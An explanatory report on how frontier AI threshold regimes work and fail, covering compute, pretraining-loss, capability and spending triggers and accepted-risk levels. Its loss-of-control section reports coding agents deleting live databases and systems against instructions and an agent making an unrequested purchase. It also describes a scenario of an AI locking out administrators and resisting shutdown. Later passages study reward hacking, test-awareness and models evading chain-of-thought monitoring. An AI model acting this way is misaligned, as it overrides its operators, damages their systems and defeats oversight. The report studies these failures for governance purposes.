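# How frontier AI governance regimes fail, and what capability thresholds can and cannot prevent

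## What a threshold regime is and the ways it can fail

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Companies and governments that want to limit the dangers of these models mostly write their rules around thresholds. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties, such as tighter security, closer monitoring and sometimes a halt. A threshold regime consists of the thresholds, tests and duties, together with the people who hold developers to them.

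There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, capability combined with danger, or the computing power used in training, and notes that some people consider the term hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts models that outperform everything in wide use for at least twelve months. Both definitions depend on how a model compares with others, so a model can stop counting as frontier while remaining just as capable of harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a narrow system trained on particular data may also be dangerous despite scoring poorly on general tests. The label is therefore much more useful for choosing which developers to monitor than for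 judging which systems are dangerous.

AI models vary greatly in how dangerous they are, so thresholds treat them differently, even though a single rule for all would be simpler. A chess program or a language model from 2018 poses no risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's first policy on the subject (2023) required no special measures for either. The abilities that do cause worry are often useful too. A model that helps chemists find medicines might help someone else find toxins. Thresholds let the useful work go on until there is evidence of danger. They also have political appeal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that people who want a moratorium and people who think it too early to worry could both accept a rule that stops development only where tests find dangerous abilities, as long as the tests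 are accurate enough.

### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. For a long time, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

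A risk threshold sets how likely and how large a harm can be before it becomes unacceptable. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier developers typically publish no such number, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Measures closer to actual harm are harder to estimate, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) base their advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* on this trade-off. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but compute is a very imperfect proxy for danger, so they recommend using it only as a first filter. Capability is a better proxy and can still be tested, so they recommend using it to trigger safeguards. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.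 They would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. This means deciding how much harm is tolerable, tracing the ways a model could cause it, and finding the capability level at which the harm would exceed that amount.

Models with the same capability can add different amounts of risk, depending on who can use them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage per success. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected loss rises to $300 million, so the model has added $200 million. The same model would add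 less if its developer admitted only vetted customers, and might add more if the developer published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Existing policies already define thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

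### Where the frameworks came from

In September 2023 Anthropic, working from METR's idea, published the first safety framework, a developer's public policy that sets its thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. It modelled its tiers loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that lawmakers then built on these documents in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rules under the EU's AI Act.

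### The seven links

Most of these policies rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a named measure or stop if a named capability appears. Seven things have to happen for such a commitment to prevent anything. Anthropic's first policy covered all seven for one hazard, a model that can copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

1. Someone names the hazard. Anthropic named two broad sources of catastrophe, deliberate misuse and "autonomy and replication"; self-copying belongs to the latter.
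2. They choose a measure. Anthropic chose the model's success rate on a list of tasks that a system would need to master to gather resources and survive on its own.
3. They set a line, which in this case was success on half of the tasks overall.
4. They test the model. This takes elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, and Anthropic undertook to count abilities that a further outlay of less than 1% of the training cost could bring out.
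5. They apply safeguards. Above the line, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights.
6. Someone enforces the decision. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outran the protections in place, and made itself the judge of when that was.
7. They revise the rule. Changes needed the approval of Anthropic's board, and the company undertook to define its next tier before training any model that had reached this one.

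This sequence is much like the standard risk management procedure in other industries, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes as planning, identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating risk. Ziosi and colleagues worry that most AI-specific standards date from before general-purpose models, and that the science changes too fast for a stable consensus to form.

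The rule fails if any one link is broken. A policy may set no threshold for a hazard. Anterola and colleagues found none for cyberattacks in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026, although the company continued to test for the ability. A policy may also set a threshold but provide no way to tell when a model has crossed it. One of Anthropic's earlier thresholds was a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The company defined this in fairly precise numbers, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted it for not saying how it would measure them.

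METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks gives a rough idea of which parts of a threshold regime are most often missing. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to eliciting a model's full abilities in tests. These counts cover only written commitments, and they go out of date quickly. Anthropic, one of the eight with conditions for halting, dropped its promise to pause about two months later. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that standardised external audits do not exist, which makes it harder to establish whether companies do what they have written.

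Rules for a technology that changes every few months have to change too, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between 1.0 and 3.4. But a company that can revise its policy to correct a badly placed threshold can also move a threshold because it is inconvenient.

### The harms: loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators do not intend or cannot readily stop. The term covers everything from a nuisance to human extinction, so it needs to be divided into degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works on advanced AI, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate their economic cost. It rated these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard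 it is to interrupt the harm) to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

Deviation is a departure from what people intended that does limited damage and is easy to stop. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's live database after users had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought an item when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They put the upper limit of deviation at roughly $1.4 billion in losses, a figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level cyberattacks that they adjusted for inflation.

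Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps with heavy losses. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and staff eventually pull the machines offline while the system resists. Eight of the twelve scenarios involve bounded loss of control. The other four end in human extinction, which is strict loss of control because it is permanent and affects everyone.

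The boundaries are less precise than the dollar figure suggests. Stix and colleagues had too little information to measure persistence separately, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. Their chart therefore has no proper place for a program that does little damage but that nobody can delete, which is one of the cases a regulator might most want to catch early.

Stix and colleagues also decline to call deviation loss of control, since none of the scenarios with cost estimates falls that low. Official definitions differ on this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers the wiped database. The *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which clearly excludes it. Regime designers seem better off keeping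 deviation on the scale as its lowest degree, since even Stix and colleagues allow that some of these small events may be early warnings of large ones.

Small incidents also show that capability thresholds tend to miss failures that require no new ability. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) treat this as part of a wider pattern in which an institution installs an agent legitimately and the agent then exceeds the limits its operators intended. They argue that this pattern requires no ability that models lack today. A rule triggered only by a new ability will not respond to it, but limiting the agent's permissions would have helped in the Amazon case.

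Misuse, the more familiar harm, happens when a person wants to do damage and an AI system helps. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the standard examples, and most capability thresholds describe help of this kind. A developer can guard against misuse by refusing requests, watching for suspicious customers and restricting access, but these safeguards all assume that the danger comes from the user. To guard against loss of control, the developer has to treat its own model as a possible source of danger, including while the model is still inside the company. Securing the model's weights helps against both harms. A single event can also involve both. METR noted in 2023 that a terrorist group could deliberately release a self-copying model that nobody could then shut down.

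### How the regime itself gives out

A threshold regime exists to prevent loss of control and misuse. Dropped commitments, weak laws and political override injure no one directly, but they remove that protection. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant called governance failure a direct cause of other harms, especially racing between developers and unsafe deployment. Another objected that a failure to govern does not harm the people who govern; they have simply failed at their jobs. Both remarks are consistent with treating governance failure as a loss of protection rather than a direct injury. A year without harm therefore proves little about a regime, which may have collapsed without any harm following yet. Harm may also occur while every rule is in force, if nobody had identified the hazard.

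Competition weakens companies' safety commitments. Safeguards take money and time, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind one that does not. METR recognised this problem in 2023 and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Commitments often weaken through assessments of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models or tools already pose. Marginal risk is worth assessing, but if the baseline includes rivals' models, each careless release makes the next one look more acceptable. Anthropic's first policy excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for this reason. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that such policies are good at controlling decisions within a single organisation but poor at adapting when outside conditions change.

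Law is the obvious remedy because it can bind careless companies as well as careful ones. It fails when it lets developers set their own thresholds or gives no authority the means to check them. Such a law can change very little even when developers fully comply with it.

Even a well-made rule can fail through an override, in which officials, or a public that has lost patience or belief, set aside or replace a safeguard for reasons other than the evidence it rests on. The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A change of administration ended that requirement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) records that a later executive order revoked the earlier federal safety requirements. The threshold was among them, and it would have been revoked regardless of what models could do at the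 time.

Public perception can also weaken safeguards, though more slowly. Stix and colleagues fear that if people call every deleted database a loss of control, the public will come to see serious losses of control as remote and speculative. Officials would then find it easy to drop the safeguards against them.

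## Choosing what the threshold measures

Nobody can yet estimate risk reliably, so a threshold has to measure a proxy for it. A blood alcohol limit, for example, uses a proxy for dangerous driving. By the end of 2026 there were four main candidates for frontier AI: the computing used in training, pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text before its later training), tested capability, and the size or spending of the developer.

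| Measure | What it tracks | Who can check it | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much arithmetic went into one model | The developer, and anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training data | Before training starts |
| Pretraining loss | How well the raw model predicts unfamiliar text | The developer, or an auditor with access to the raw model and an agreed test text | During pretraining, before later training begins |
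| Tested capability | What the model can do in tests | The developer, and outsiders with enough access | Mostly after training |
| Developer spending | How large the developer's AI work is | Accountants and public authorities | From last year's accounts and this year's budget |

### Training compute

Developers usually estimate the compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, with the formula

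C = 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which makes six.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws. Anyone who knows the parameter and token counts can repeat the calculation.

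Training compute is a poor guide to ability. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token, and only those count towards the estimate of its training compute. To reach 10²⁵ operations, Alibaba would have had to train it on more than 500 trillion tokens, about 36 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet Qwen scores 145 to Llama's 129 on an index of general ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

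The formula also covers only pretraining. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that pretraining made up roughly 99% of training compute when compute thresholds first appeared, and cite industry estimates that later stages had grown to between 10% and 20% of the total by mid-2025. They list questions that a statute would now have to settle, such as whether to count the compute one model uses to write practice material for another, whether to count work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether training ever ends for a model that goes on learning after release. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states could adopt the same threshold and still cover different models. Developers would also have a reason to prefer whichever accounting method kept them below the threshold.

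### How a fixed compute line ages

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. The rate is hard to measure because benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) become too easy within months or years, and old and new models have often taken different ones. To compare models across benchmarks, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model that places the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale. They estimated that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls to about a sixth each year.

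If an ability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will take C₀/6ᵗ operations after t years. A requirement of 10²⁶ operations falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It drops below 10²⁵ after log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, a little over 15 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate the same fall takes 25 months, and a bill can easily spend that long in a legislature.

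In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, also reports his view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶.

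Anthropic may still be subject to laws that use that number. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN noted that the company's Mythos and Fable models may well have taken more. But a rival that trained only smaller models could reach similar abilities and have no obligations under a rule based on 10²⁶ alone. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. At a sixfold yearly rate, that tenfold cut would delay this problem by about 15 months.

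The same trend threatens treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either start large or keep expanding. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to be dangerous.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper and companies buy more of it, models that are no longer remarkable cross the threshold. Critics made this complaint about SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Legislators had tried to address the problem by adding a second condition, that the computing cost at least $100 million.

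### Reasoning models and computing at the time of use

The number of operations used in training predicted a model's ability fairly well while companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining bigger. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI taught it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

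According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI also scaled up pretraining roughly another tenfold for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. OpenAI soon retired the model. GPT-4.5 scores 138 on Epoch AI's index, while o3, a reasoning model released two months later, scores 147. Since o1, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

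Reasoning models also become more capable when they write more before answering. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so writing ten times as much takes about ten times as much computing, none of which is counted in C. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this improvement inference gain. In one of their examples, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a new technique for combining many attempts at a problem. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens.

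Ability can also come from the software around the model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Restricted material, such as classified data on pathogens or software vulnerabilities, is another source. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

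All this weakens any rule based on a fixed property of the model, such as compute or pretraining loss. Capability tests do better, but only if testers give the model as much thinking time and as many tools as a determined user would. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, since the most a model can do is increasingly hard to find.

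### Pretraining loss

A threshold based on pretraining loss doesn't become outdated in the way a compute threshold does, because loss reflects better methods as well as more compute. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. If p were one half every time, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and would be 2 in this example.

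In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry and published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The main passage, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

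The proposal is attractive because loss summarises broad ability in one number and does not max out as quickly as benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and it might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

That level may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. If the faster pace holds, its successors will enter the window two and a half to four months later. But the acceleration could be partly an artefact. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code,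 and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it leaves out reinforcement learning, developers can easily manipulate it, and limiting it could make training more dangerous.

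The evidence for the first drawback is strong. The table gives the losses and scores from Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 reports them, next to Epoch AI's public scores. Anthropic's index is an internal version of Epoch's. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different material, so their loss figures are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
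| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, also called 3.6) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was much more capable. The three Sonnets would have been indistinguishable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153.

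Loss did follow ability more closely in 2026. 机器之心 reports that loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 between Claude Fable 5 in June and Anthropic's best internal model in November, while Anthropic's index rose from 170 to 186. So loss can be informative when a company is improving its pretraining. But a regulator can't know beforehand which kind of training will produce the next advance.

Companies can manipulate a model's loss because customers never see it. Kaplan worries that a company could change the last part of pretraining, or add a second training objective, so that the raw model predicts text less well while the finished product works just as well. An index of finished abilities is harder to manipulate, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to look weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives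 the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes of method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, even when no one is gaming the measure, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average of 0.75. Both have a total loss of 225 and predict the passage equally well, yet the second appears much closer to a limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters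 removes the difference. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text, so this seems the easiest of the problems to fix.

The third drawback concerns loss of control. If pretraining were capped, companies would probably apply more reinforcement learning to smaller raw models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), and a mistake in one can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's figures for four recent Claude models that went through later training together. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

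This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test, so it may have behaved better because it suspected one. The opposite worry also has some support. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

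Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party applied it, because it would slow development somewhat and could be amended. They doubt it would be enough, since further training may already be able to turn existing raw models into superhuman AI researchers. Loss would not have to be as reliable a measure if it were used as an alarm instead of a limit. A sudden drop could require a developer to test early and tell a regulator, and a false alarm would lead only to some unnecessary testing.

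### Tested capability

Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds an index of finished abilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also argues for tracking AI's share of the work of building new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

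Tests of the finished model capture the effects of reinforcement learning and better methods, whatever the training cost. This supports Koessler and colleagues' advice to let capability trigger safeguards. But the tests are much less precise than a compute figure. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from about 159 to 166. On Anthropic's version of the index, which uses the best internal settings for Claude models, it scores 169.9. With the frontier advancing 14 points a year, the gap between the two scores equals about half a year of progress. A law with a threshold of 165 would have to specify whose index and which settings to use.

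A general index also gives little information about any particular danger, because it measures overall ability. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about pathogens. Safety frameworks therefore use separate tests for each hazard.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using dangerous abilities to decide whether a law applies at all. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and part of the purpose of regulation is to find out. Some dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer that comes under the law only when it finds something dangerous has a reason not to look. This last objection seems the most serious, and it suggests that the duty to test should depend on some other measure.

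### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the duty to comply depend on the company. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A legislature could instead count only spending on computing, or combine the two measures.

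They think frontier AI is much more like banking than like drug development. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, because drug development is slow and a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because financial products change often and a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. An AI company's models and training methods may likewise change several times a year, while the list of companies able to spend $1 billion changes slowly.

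Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to stop a reckless launch. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. Rules for the company can cover these dangers, which rules for individual models miss. Company rules can also apply before the company has built anything dangerous, so they are well suited to models that it uses internally and never releases.

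A high spending threshold spares start-ups, and authorities can check it from company accounts without understanding how the models work. But the sample text counts only spending on work with an "express or foreseeable aim" of building broadly capable AI, and companies could argue about which budgets that includes.

The larger weakness is that training a model to a dangerous level of ability gets cheaper every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of training to a given ability by a factor of about 7.8 a year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $130 million in a year and $16 million in two. The leading companies would still be over the spending threshold, but a follower could reach the same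 ability while spending well under it. A rule for large developers therefore covers whoever is likely to reach a dangerous ability first, but gradually stops covering those who reach it later.

### When a legal proxy stops tracking its target

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that laws use proxies all the time and that this is not wrong in itself. A proxy becomes a problem when its connection to its target weakens and the law stays the same. The drafters of SB 1047 chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, which they expected to be much bigger. But the next major advance, o1, improved largely through reinforcement learning and thinking time.

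Setting a legal threshold can also weaken the connection between the measure and what it is meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain by hitting a particular value. When training runs of 10²⁶ operations began to carry legal duties, developers had a new reason to keep a run at 9 × 10²⁵.

Regular updates are the obvious remedy, but someone has to decide what the threshold should track. A compute threshold meant to cover a fixed level of danger has to fall about sixfold a year, and it will soon cover universities and small companies. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced developers, it has to rise as they grow, and it will miss models that would have alarmed everyone two years earlier. No single number can do both, so if the legislature doesn't choose, the agency that updates the number will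 have to. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that agencies will have enough expertise to do this well.

Compute is most defensible as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Thousands of organisations train AI models, and testing every model for help with weapons would be very expensive and mostly pointless. A compute threshold exempts nearly all of these organisations at almost no cost, before they spend anything on training. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a property of the model. Compute works well as a filter as long as crossing the threshold leads only to cheap duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, because covering a harmless model then wastes little money. If crossing it led to a halt in development, every mistake would cost far more, so developers would try much harder to stay below the threshold.

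The filter's remaining weakness is that it can miss dangerous models. Adding a spending threshold would help if developers had to notify and test when they crossed either threshold. This would have covered a large company that kept every training run below 10²⁶, but it would not cover a small company that reached a dangerous ability cheaply. To cover that case, a regulator would need the power to order tests on a particular model, whatever it cost to train. Legislators could also give the compute threshold an expiry date. Efficiency is improving sixfold a year, so if that date is more than about 15 months away, the compute needed for a given ability can fall more than tenfold before anyone has to review the threshold.

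## Setting the line and the risk that is accepted

Tested capability is the best trigger available for safeguards, but someone still has to decide how much capability is too much. Most developers have set this line by describing an ability that sounds alarming. Koessler and colleagues object that developers who do this mostly consider whether a model could cause a disaster and pay little attention to how likely that is. It is therefore hard to tell from the description alone whether the line is too loose or too strict, as it might be if hardly anyone who wanted to misuse the model could get access to it.

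### From an accepted risk to a capability line

Koessler and colleagues would instead start with a specific harm, such as deaths from a biological attack, and a maximum acceptable likelihood of that harm. They would then identify the ways a model could contribute to it, and set the capability threshold at the point where a model without safeguards would raise the likelihood above that maximum.

Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. A new model without safeguards would raise the chance to 0.3% and the expected number to 0.06 a year, or one about every 17 years. Now suppose the accepted level is 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. That corresponds to a 0.2% chance per attempt, so the capability threshold should be set at the level of ability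 that would raise the chance to 0.2%. The new model exceeds this threshold, so its safeguards would have to deny its help to at least half of the attempts. If they denied it to exactly half, the average chance of success would be 0.1% + ½ × 0.2% = 0.2%.

The phrase "whatever ability" is the weak point, because no test measures the chance that a real attack succeeds. Testers can measure how well a novice follows a laboratory procedure with a model's help, but experts then have to guess what that means for an attacker, with few past incidents to go on. The information they need is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. Koessler and colleagues therefore want these estimates to inform the threshold but not determine it. They also warn that a company has a reason to produce low estimates, and suggest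 assigning each step of the attack to a different assessor.

An accepted level of risk means little unless it is clear which harms count towards it. US regulators of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A limit for AI would have to define its scope just as carefully. If it counted only harm within 12 months of a model's release, it would miss harm from a weapons project that took three years.

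### Who decides how much is acceptable

The calculation doesn't show whether one success every 25 years is tolerable. That depends on how much people value the model's benefits, what they would pay to avoid the harm, and how cautious they want to be when the estimates are poor. Regulators in other fields accept very different levels of risk. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels accept one in 100 billion, a limit 100,000 times stricter.

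Frontier AI companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, usually without stating the level. METR (2025) found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks". The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them (summarised in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025), but each company still chooses its own.

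Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the acceptable level of risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason for this. Most people who would suffer from AI-enabled cyberattacks never agreed to the risk, and public opinion can take a long time to change the behaviour of those who impose it. Whoever chooses the level, publishing it before testing a model helps, because a company that has already built an expensive model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable.

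### What companies have written down

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company got 0% if it never mentioned the practice and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

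Accepted risk was one of the weakest areas. Every company scored below 25% on it, and none gave a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of this it would accept. xAI set its threshold for severe misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and gave no figure for loss of control. Nobody can derive a capability threshold from severity alone. Safeguards against loss of control scored even lower, with a median of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

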